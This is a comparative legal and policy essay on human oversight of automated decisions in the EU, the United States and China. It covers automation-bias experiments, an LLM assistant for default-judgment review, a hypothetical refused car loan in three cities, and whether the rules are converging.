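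Laux and Ruschemeier know of no EU law before the AI Act that names a cognitive bias. The Act names automation bias, which psychologists had studied for decades, notably in aviation, but does not explain why it names no other. People also show algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about automation bias in the manual is not enough to comply with Article 14, even though its wording requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. The article also requires *effective* oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know that it has achieved this. Wisconsin's judges receive similar warnings with COMPAS scores.

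The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of the bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank sets the officer's daily workload, which affects how tired she gets, and decides whether anyone will hold her to account for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier think the bank must therefore make its staff aware of the bias too, although Article 26 does not mention it.

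Proving a breach would be difficult, because an officer who agrees with one mistaken score may have made the same mistake on her own. Revealing a bias takes many decisions, and experiments are expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the approval times of each case for signs of inattention. Michigan's fraud system left evidence of this sort when it completed several stages within seconds.

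Even experts may disagree about which decisions were wrong. Suppose a provider of recruitment software promises to invite women to interviews at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the target. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and European discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer lets the list stand, she may have trusted the software too much or judged the case correctly.

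Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards for Article 14 to refer to current psychological research, so that companies have to keep up with it. They also warn against making overseers too distrustful of the system. A loan officer who rejects sound recommendations to prove her independence would refuse some people who should have had a loan. By naming only automation bias, the Act appears to treat wrongly rejecting a recommendation as a less serious error.

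### Adding people without evidence

Other governments also assume that people can do this work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by automated systems, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if those decisions are subject to meaningful human review.

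Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggested people could not reliably provide the oversight that the policies called for. He also argues that the policies can cause harm, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, and the agency and the software company can then blame that person when she does not.

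Green had run some of the relevant experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In 2019 they showed about 550 people recruited online short profiles of criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. People who also saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

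In a larger experiment in 2021, with 2,140 participants, Green and Chen found that a risk score could change people's priorities as well as their predictions. Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant or grant a government loan. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced lending by 8.3 per cent. The participants were not judges or officials, who may behave differently. Pennsylvania's judges, for example, overwhelmingly ignored the score the state gave them.

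### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and they decided how much to repay after receiving a loan in a game. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

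Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system's advice, and 477 had the generic system's. All three groups earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers showed users of both systems how each characteristic affected the system's grade, and told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

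The professionals who decided alone tended to prefer women to men and Germans to Italians. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who received its advice discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the bias against men but did not reduce bias by nationality. People were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

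The machine influenced these professionals only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But a weak influence adds up over many decisions. If the machine always recommends the man, and recruiters who would otherwise choose evenly follow it 55 per cent of the time, 1,000 decisions will produce 550 jobs for men and 450 for women. An inspector who read the files one by one would probably miss the pattern, because no single decision would look like automation bias.

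Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, because people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The experiment leaves out much of real recruitment, since participants could not telephone applicants and did not risk discrimination claims. Most participants would have earned more by following either system than they did from their own choices. Resisting the biased system therefore cost them money, which is realistic for a bank employee with a target to meet.

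In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also seldom learned whether earlier decisions had turned out well. The research centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the results continuously. Article 14 does not explicitly require either.

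### Law students and a language model

An American experiment gave better results. When a company sues someone for a debt and the person does not respond, a court can rule for the company without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. In Los Angeles only 6 per cent of people sued for debts respond. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average 55 pages.

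In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. They found that the court should have rejected 4 per cent of the requests outright, reduced the amount in 10 per cent and required corrections in 32 per cent. Human reviewers working without AI assistance had missed all these errors.

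They then built an assistant that uses a large language model. For each requirement, the model finds relevant passages in the file, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the file. The assistant recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied and links its explanation to the quotations.

The researchers tested it on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Half of the reviews were done with the assistant and half without it. The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time spent on each requirement by about a quarter. The table gives the share of correct answers.

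| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of everyone who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
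| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided. The largest gains came where someone has to search many pages for one fact. Checking a date in a highlighted sentence is much quicker than finding it, so a busy reviewer has less reason to accept the answer unchecked.

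This evidence for human review is encouraging but limited. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's lawyers, and they had a checklist that the court does not use. The assistant was also right most of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who have to resist a bad system. It also does not prove that the quotations made the difference, because no group used the assistant without them.

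### What reviewers should see

Other studies suggest that the form of the advice matters. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Software that highlighted passages cut their reading time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI-written summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Colorado's law, by contrast, exempts tools used solely to summarise information for human review.

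An explanation that mainly persuades can make a reviewer's judgement worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined how people assessed the accuracy of sentences with a model's help in cases where the model had little confidence. When people saw the model's judgement along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences it got wrong than people with no help. Showing them two outputs that reached contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this effect. A reviewer who sees a case for each answer has to choose between them instead of simply agreeing with a single well-argued one.

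Offering alternative answers also has limits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model answered wrongly. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it answered correctly. The gain was 5.3 points on the questions it answered wrongly, too small to distinguish from chance. On those questions, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

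This is a problem for a common arrangement in which software decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. The software's advice is least reliable in the doubtful cases, so it would make sense to show the person only the evidence there, without the software's answer. A bank could ask the loan officer to record her own view before she sees the score, as Colorado's draft rules indirectly encourage employers to do. Neither measure is expensive, although both would reduce the time that automation saves.

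In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise lawmakers who expect that adding a person to a faulty automated system will combine the strengths of both. A mixed system has its own faults. For example, the person may lose the skill to decide unaided or have to take over at the worst moment. They want the law to specify the person's role, since correcting errors, giving reasons, treating someone with respect and taking responsibility call for different arrangements. Article 14 has a clear aim, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but that aim covers several of these roles.

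Green would require a public agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions, and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The AI Act does not go as far, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to require experiments for every high-risk system. A test on a few hundred past cases, some containing deliberate errors, would cost less and give a bank better evidence of its officers' capacity than their training certificates.

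### Would a better machine be enough?

If people correct machines so unreliably, the law could aim for better machines instead. Huq's "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" is the best-known version of this idea. In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted rates match the actual ones. Among people to whom a bank assigns a 20 per cent chance of default, about 20 in 100 should default. Calibration alone is not enough, because a bank that gave every applicant the average risk would also be calibrated but could not tell them apart. Huq's proposal goes beyond statistical calibration to include due process, privacy and equality.

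The right Huq proposes would have helped the people MiDAS wrongly accused, because no serious standard of accuracy would have allowed its error rate. But an applicant who is refused cannot tell whether the score was calibrated, because checking that requires thousands of other people's files. Somebody else would have to test the system and publish the results, so the right would depend on regulators even more than Article 22 does.

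Lobel would go further and let automation replace people where it performs better. The experiments partly support her. The language model beat unaided law students on all seven requirements, and most of the European professionals would have earned more by following the AI. Models are also improving quickly, while a loan officer still has only the same four minutes. If an automated check is more accurate, keeping a human decision-maker on principle harms the people whom the human wrongly refuses.

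Her argument depends on measuring which performs better, and that is easier for default judgments than for loans, because one can check whether a judge's file contains a sworn declaration. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, it has no results for the 300 it refused, who are the people with a complaint. By the researchers' own figures, the biased system in the European experiment was about 92 per cent accurate and the fair system 85 per cent, but accuracy does not settle whether an employer may use someone's gender to predict her work.

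On accuracy, most of the experiments fit Adam-Prassl's conclusion that the European right to a human decision has failed. The conclusion is too sweeping as an account of the law, because Article 22 has been useful whether or not human involvement improves decisions. OQ used it to challenge SCHUFA's claim that the banks made the decisions, and the Amsterdam drivers used it to show that Uber's reviews were symbolic. Because the article exempts genuine human decisions, both companies had to show that a person had really made the decision.

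### What a person adds

Supporters of the European approach can reply that accuracy was never the only purpose of human oversight. Experiments on error rates cannot refute the dignity argument of Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley, because it applies even to correct decisions. Green, who is sceptical of oversight, accepts part of this argument, noting that people find evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising and that decisions involving ethical judgement and individual circumstances need a person.

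The argument does not justify every human decision-maker. The interviews in which American loan officers asked married women for a doctor's letter about birth control were more degrading than a score. Dignity seems to require that someone listens to the applicant and can act on what she says. A reviewer who meets a refused applicant afterwards can do this better than an officer who silently approves 200 files a day. The Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation and a review serves this purpose more directly than Article 14, which an overseer can satisfy without ever speaking to an applicant.

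One argument for human oversight is that somebody must be answerable when a decision goes wrong, and a program cannot lose its job, apologise or give evidence in court. But naming a person is not enough if she could not have prevented the mistake, and Green's warning about blame applies particularly to junior staff. The European professionals put their employer's interests first even when they had doubts about fairness. The Platform Work Directive deals with part of this problem by forbidding platforms to dismiss or discipline overseers for overriding the software, whereas the AI Act requires only that overseers have "necessary support".

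Responsibility therefore makes most sense at senior levels, where people choose the system, set its targets and can switch it off. In Michigan, the agency's director, rather than the examiners handling individual files, stopped the automatic fraud findings. She had reports about the whole system and the authority to act on them, and her decision protected later claimants, including those who did not know how to appeal.

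## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether the rules are converging

American, European and Chinese rules differ in how far they equip a person to find and correct a computer's mistakes. The table compares eight of these rules.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the human must do | Who can invoke it | Who is exempt | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene on request, with authority to change the result | The person affected; regulators can also act on their own | Decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly accepted, subject to safeguards | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; damages |
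| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing | Explain, listen and review the decision | The applicant | Mortgage lenders and most loans over €100,000 | Penalties that each member state sets |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | A platform wants to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account | Take the decision | The worker or her representatives | Employers that are not digital platforms | Fines up to the GDPR's maximum |
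| AI Act, Article 14 (EU, from December 2027) | A high-risk system goes on the market or into use | Understand, override or stop the system | Regulators; anyone can complain to them | Most systems already on the market | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Federal credit statutes (US) | A refusal of credit | Nothing | The applicant | Almost no lender | Damages, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages |
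| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | An adverse decision that a tool materially influenced | Re-examine the evidence without defaulting to the output, if commercially reasonable | The person affected can ask; only the attorney general can sue | Most health-care providers, fraud prevention, probably public bodies | Usually 60 days to correct the violation, then a possible lawsuit |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 (China) | An automated decision with a major influence on someone's rights | Not specified | The person affected | State bodies, where a special rule applies | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; compensation |
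| Administrative Penalty Law, Article 41 (China) | An authority uses monitoring equipment to collect evidence | Check the record, though the law does not require a person to do it | Anyone facing a penalty | Other kinds of automated administration | The authority cannot use the record |

Colorado's law gives reviewers the most detailed instructions, but nobody can enforce them yet. Breaching Article 22 of the GDPR can bring much larger fines, though its text requires only "human intervention".

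### One refused loan in three cities

Suppose a woman in Frankfurt, Denver or Hangzhou applies in January 2027 for a car loan of €15,000 or the equivalent. The bank's software refuses her before any employee sees the application. Her credit file wrongly shows a late payment, and no database records that she will start a better-paid job in February.

Before the bank decides, she has the most protection in Frankfurt. The bank there may automate the decision only under one of Article 22's exceptions, and will probably argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract. It must also tell her that software makes such decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The Denver bank only has to post a prominent public notice that it uses the tool. The Hangzhou bank must assess the effect on her personal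 information in advance, but does not have to show her the assessment. She could tell the bank beforehand that she refuses a decision by software alone, but she would have to know about this right and find someone there to tell.

After the bank refuses her, she is best off in Denver. Within 30 days she receives an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, the credit bureau's name and the score. Colorado law also requires an explanation of the tool's role. If the late payment was a main reason, she learns of the mistake without asking. The Frankfurt bank must tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a person, but she has to request the explanation. Under the Chinese data law, she may have to request everything.

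If she does ask in Frankfurt, the bank must explain its assessment. If the bank relied on a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA, SCHUFA must explain how it reached that score. She may have to persist to get these explanations. Rijo reports that in May 2025, after the Court of Justice's ruling on credit explanations in the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to supply proper information within four weeks. The Hangzhou bank also owes her an explanation, although it could try to satisfy her with a general description of its system.

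She can have the false late payment corrected in all three cities, and in about the same time. An American bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond to a request for correction. Chinese regulations from 2013 give a credit bureau 20 days to check an objection and reply in writing. These rights apply whether a person or a program refused the loan.

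The new job is a harder case because the data are correct but incomplete. The Frankfurt bank must let her mention the job and must then review both its assessment and its decision. The Denver bank must have a trained employee look at relevant evidence, which should include her employment contract, unless it can show that a review is not commercially reasonable, which would be hard for a large bank. The review might still take 45 days. In Hangzhou she can refuse the automated decision, but the law does not specify what the bank must do next. The bank should at least have suitable staff, because the banking regulator requires a manual review mechanism for online loans.

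If the bank ignores her, the Frankfurt applicant can go to court or complain to Hesse's data protection commissioner, whose office rejected OQ's complaint about SCHUFA in 2020. The Denver applicant can sue if the bank didn't send a notice required by federal law, but not if it didn't provide a human review. The Hangzhou applicant can sue a company that rejects her data rights request, and the company must give its reasons for the rejection. She would probably be the first well-known litigant to ask a court what the right to refuse means for a loan.

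No rule in any of the three cities requires the bank to lend her the money. Someone who only needs a false entry removed can get that done almost equally well in any of the three, but someone whose circumstances have changed is better off in Frankfurt if she knows to ask.

### Where the three views fail

The refused loan shows that the European, American and Chinese views of human participation describe reasonably well where each system began. The Frankfurt applicant is entitled to a hearing. The Denver applicant gets reasons under a system that Congress designed to restrain prejudiced loan officers, and the Hangzhou bank has reviewers mainly because a regulator feared bad models. But these views explain governments' recent actions less well.

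Jones's account of American law, in which computers are associated with fairness, fits the lending rules and Amazon's defence of its automatic dismissals. It doesn't fit Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on computer matches, or the rules on human review that Colorado and California have since adopted. Federal agencies under President Trump must also provide human review of high-impact AI decisions when appropriate, which suggests that Americans don't simply trust machines more than officials.

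*One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku article by the doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun, suggests a less cultural explanation, attributing the differences between the three systems partly to their institutions. Sun notes that American federalism tends to produce fragmented rules. Colorado, for example, could adopt human review even if Texas did not. Sun also discusses Bradford's description of the United States as market-driven, the EU as rights-oriented and China as state-led. She cites Wenlong Li's objection that these labels miss conflicts within each system and the gap between texts and enforcement. The dispute between the White House and the states supports Li's point about internal conflicts.

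The European Commission's proposal to let banks automate loan refusals, even when a loan officer could have handled them, is hard to reconcile with the European view that software threatens the dignity of the person it judges. The governments that removed this change from their draft of February 2026 may have been defending that view. But Britain has replaced the article the Commission wants to change with a general permission, and France has let public bodies automate individual decisions since 2018. It is unlikely that either country's idea of dignity changed as quickly as its law.

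Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, explain the differences by the problem each government thought it was solving. They examined policy documents from the three systems, mostly from 2020 to early 2025, and found that American policy treats the problem as an "innovation gap", European policy as a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy as a "stability risk". Their account explains European policy better than dignity does. The Commission wants people to trust AI enough to use it, so it considers simplifying rules that seem to slow adoption. In the United States, their account, like Jones's, explains federal policy well but state policy badly.

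The Chinese view holds that somebody has to answer for a ruling, and it correctly predicts that courts will insist on a human judge. But the AI Act contains almost the same principle, so the insistence alone does not show why courts want one. The deviation alerts in Chinese courts are better evidence for the Chinese view, since European law protects judges from that kind of supervision.

Mark and Morison help explain how China can grant a right to refuse automated decisions if responsibility there runs only upward to the state. They observe that Chinese policy mostly treats private companies' algorithms as the problem, and the state as a neutral regulator or a trustworthy user of its own. On this reading, a right against a bank does little to constrain the government. This would also explain why the Hangzhou court could protect Zhou, whose employer replaced him with AI, while the Henan depositors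 whose health codes officials had turned red won almost nothing. Mark and Morison exaggerate in writing that the data protection law has "broad exemptions" for state agencies, because Article 33 applies the law to them unless a special rule exists. In practice the difference may be small, since no citizen seems to have sued the government over an automated decision.

### Do the publics differ?

A cultural explanation would be stronger if ordinary people in the three societies differed in how readily they accept machine decisions. They do differ in their views of AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole,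 and people can like AI products without accepting a program's refusal of a loan.

In 2019 the political scientist Genia Kostka reported that 80 per cent of 2,209 Chinese internet users surveyed approved of social credit systems, the public and commercial schemes that rate people's trustworthiness. In a later experiment, Kostka and two colleagues told some Chinese students how the authorities could use such systems for repression, and support fell. Approval therefore depends at least partly on what people have heard, and a government can control that more easily than it can control culture.

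Americans are more wary of automated scores than their credit laws might suggest. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 68 per cent found it unacceptable for companies to use automated personal finance scores that draw on many kinds of data. Majorities also objected to automated screening of job applicants and to risk scores in parole decisions. In a 2020 study, Theo Araujo and colleagues asked 958 adults in the Netherlands about decisions in health, the media and the courts. Respondents often rated automated decisions as good as or better than those of human experts, although they worried about the risks of automation in general.

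These surveys asked different questions in different years, so they cannot rank the three publics. They still fit poorly with Jones's contrast, which would lead us to expect the Americans to be relaxed and the Dutch to object. In a more direct comparison published in 2024, Xiao Ge and colleagues found that Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. But the participants were imagining AI in their surroundings, not contesting its decisions. A better test would show people in all three societies the same loan refusal and vary only whether a person or a machine had refused it.

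People may also object more to the procedure than to the machine. In experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, Americans considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and reached decisions that people could understand. People refused credit might feel the same way wherever they live. If so, the Consumer Credit Directive's combination of an explanation and a chance to speak would suit applicants outside Europe too.

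### The case for convergence

The texts of the rules have become more alike. A 2025 comparison of EU and Chinese legislation on transparency, automated decisions and recommendation algorithms found that both systems increasingly regulate algorithms directly, with similar language and rules. It also found differences rooted in each system's social and political context, and concluded that these make it hard to transplant one system's model into the other.

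Sun finds that all three systems now concentrate on high-risk uses of AI and require transparency. The evidence of convergence on transparency is strongest for labels on AI-generated content, which the EU and China have adopted and several American states have proposed. But these labels do not help people who are refused loans. The uses treated as high-risk also differ. Chinese rules concentrate on risks such as deepfakes and AI companions, while Colorado's concentrate on jobs, housing and loans.

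Mark and Morison see another kind of convergence. They think governments everywhere have softened their rules since 2024 to favour innovation, even though those governments understand the problem differently. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his budget office put removing barriers to innovation first in its instructions to agencies. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, days after announcing a fund to mobilise €200 billion for AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI were noticeably lighter than the draft, after companies complained.

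The Chinese evidence does not fit the date well. China began to relax in late 2022, according to the account that Mark and Morison themselves cite, and Sun reports that enforcement against AI companies intensified in 2025 and early 2026. But much that has happened in the West since Mark and Morison's article supports their argument. The EU postponed its human oversight duty, Colorado abandoned annual impact assessments, and the CFPB withdrew its guidance on unexplainable credit models.

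Over the same period, California passed its law on automated dismissals, the Dutch regulator fined Uber, and the deadlines arrived for the European rights to a human review of loan decisions and account closures. So governments have mostly softened duties that apply before a decision, such as testing, assessments and advance notices, while rights that a person can use after a decision have remained in place or spread.

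Colorado's rewrite shows this, since it also defined human review more fully than before. California dropped the advance warnings proposed in its first employment bill but kept a notice after dismissal. Britain gave up its general prohibition but kept the right to contest a decision. Exceptions include the opt-out in California's privacy regulations and the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a person make the decision.

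If this pattern lasts, it will favour people who are well informed and persistent, because a right to review protects only those who use it. Testing a model before use protects every applicant. A bank that hears from few of the people it wrongly refuses has little reason to look for the fault in its model.

### Can borrowed words keep their meaning?

The best-known theoretical objection to convergence, which predates all of these rules, is the comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand's 1997 argument that legal transplants are impossible. In his view, a rule is more than its text because lawyers and judges understand it through assumptions they learned in their own legal culture. A country that copies the text does not copy those assumptions, and its own lawyers supply new ones. Legrand wrote that, at best, only "a meaningless form of words" moves from one country to another.

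Lim and Akdemir make a similar argument about courts that use the same words for judicial AI. Burnay and Circiumaru reach a related conclusion about policy in *The AI Global Order*. They expect AI governance to fragment severely even though governments agree on lofty aims such as "human-centered" AI.

The history of the European rule gives Legrand some support. Germany implemented the 1995 directive's rule as a prohibition, while Britain implemented it as a right to send a company a written notice. But the Court of Justice later ruled that the GDPR's version is a prohibition throughout the EU, and national cultures did not have to merge first. Institutions can therefore give shared words a shared meaning, but Europe, China and the United States have no common court that could do so.

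Under Legrand's theory, we would also expect Chinese judges to understand "solely by automated means" differently from European judges. We cannot yet tell whether they do, because there is no well-known Chinese judgment on the phrase. The main difference at present is that Europeans have litigated the phrase for years and reached an answer. Scholars who attribute every gap between Article 22 and Article 24 to culture have no well-known Chinese ruling on this phrase to support them.

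### Wording, scope and practice

The wording of the rules is converging fairly strongly. The Chinese right to refuse closely follows European law, as Li and Chen's comparison shows, and California's test for human involvement resembles the European regulators' guidelines. Colorado's list of what a reviewer needs is similar to what the Dutch court considered in the Uber case. The exceptions are US federal lending law, whose language about reasons and accuracy has changed little since the 1970s, and the Chinese rules on price discrimination.

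The rules have become more alike in scope in some respects, but the similarities don't follow national lines. Article 22, the Chinese right to refuse, the British replacement and California's privacy regulations apply only when a person has almost no part in the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado's law also cover decisions that a person made with a computer's help, so Colorado is closer to the EU directive than to California. I expect the wider scope to spread because courts then don't have to work out what a loan officer was thinking. Business groups will resist it because it covers more decisions, which is also why borrowers should want it.

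Coverage of government remains far apart. The GDPR binds public authorities, Colorado's law probably does not, and China's may do so only on paper.

Practice has converged least. The Dutch fine on Uber shows what European regulators can do when they choose to act, but it came six years after the French drivers' complaint. The fine is 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), which is less than half the maximum. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the violations, from 2018 to 2022, have stopped and that Uber has appealed. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions, according to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*.

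No American or Chinese regulator has imposed anything comparable for the lack of a human decision-maker. Chinese authorities can act quickly, but they choose other targets. Sun describes five cases that the market regulator publicised in February 2026, including one about websites impersonating the AI company DeepSeek. In that case the regulator was protecting a company and its customers, and none of the five cases helped people whom an algorithm had judged.

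European protections could also weaken in practice without any change to Article 22. The Uber and Ola drivers won in Amsterdam partly because they could demand their own data. Under the Digital Omnibus, an employer might refuse such a request by arguing that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a November 2026 article on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past cases, including the drivers', and concluded that similar victories would become harder. Their employer, the European Trade Union Institute, has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because drivers need Uber's records to show that nobody reviewed their cases.

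Human judgement can disappear from practice even when no legal safeguard is withdrawn. *Rule by Algorithm* (Miao, 2026) uses two case studies to examine how algorithms in China take over work that law used to do, such as regulating behaviour and managing officials, because they do it faster and more cheaply. Michigan's logic trees similarly took over the inquiry into a claimant's intentions.

Nominal review may be the most common practice. Michigan's examiners, the Dutch benefit officials and Uber's risk team worked for different employers under different laws, but all tended to confirm what the software had found. Workload and missing information explain this better than nationality does.

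### What governments have agreed together

Governments also cooperate on AI, but mostly in separate groups. According to Sun, the United States and the EU work through the G7 and similar bodies of rich countries, while China prefers the United Nations, where it stresses the needs of developing countries.

The main binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. China took no part in the negotiations. Signatories are not bound until they ratify the convention, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. No signatory ratified it in its first year.

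The convention requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. This is vaguer than Article 22. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to treat other private companies, so it may not apply to the bank in Frankfurt or Denver. American ratification would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and seems unlikely under an administration that has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

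China and the United States have agreed that humans must keep control of one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so four of the five long-established nuclear powers had now accepted the principle. None of them had to give anything up, because leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves.

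The Lima statement is not a treaty, sets up no inspections and does not define human control. A president who has six minutes to respond and sees only what an automated warning system reports would be in control in the sense that nothing could be launched without her order, but she would be in much the same position as the loan officer who has only a score to go on.
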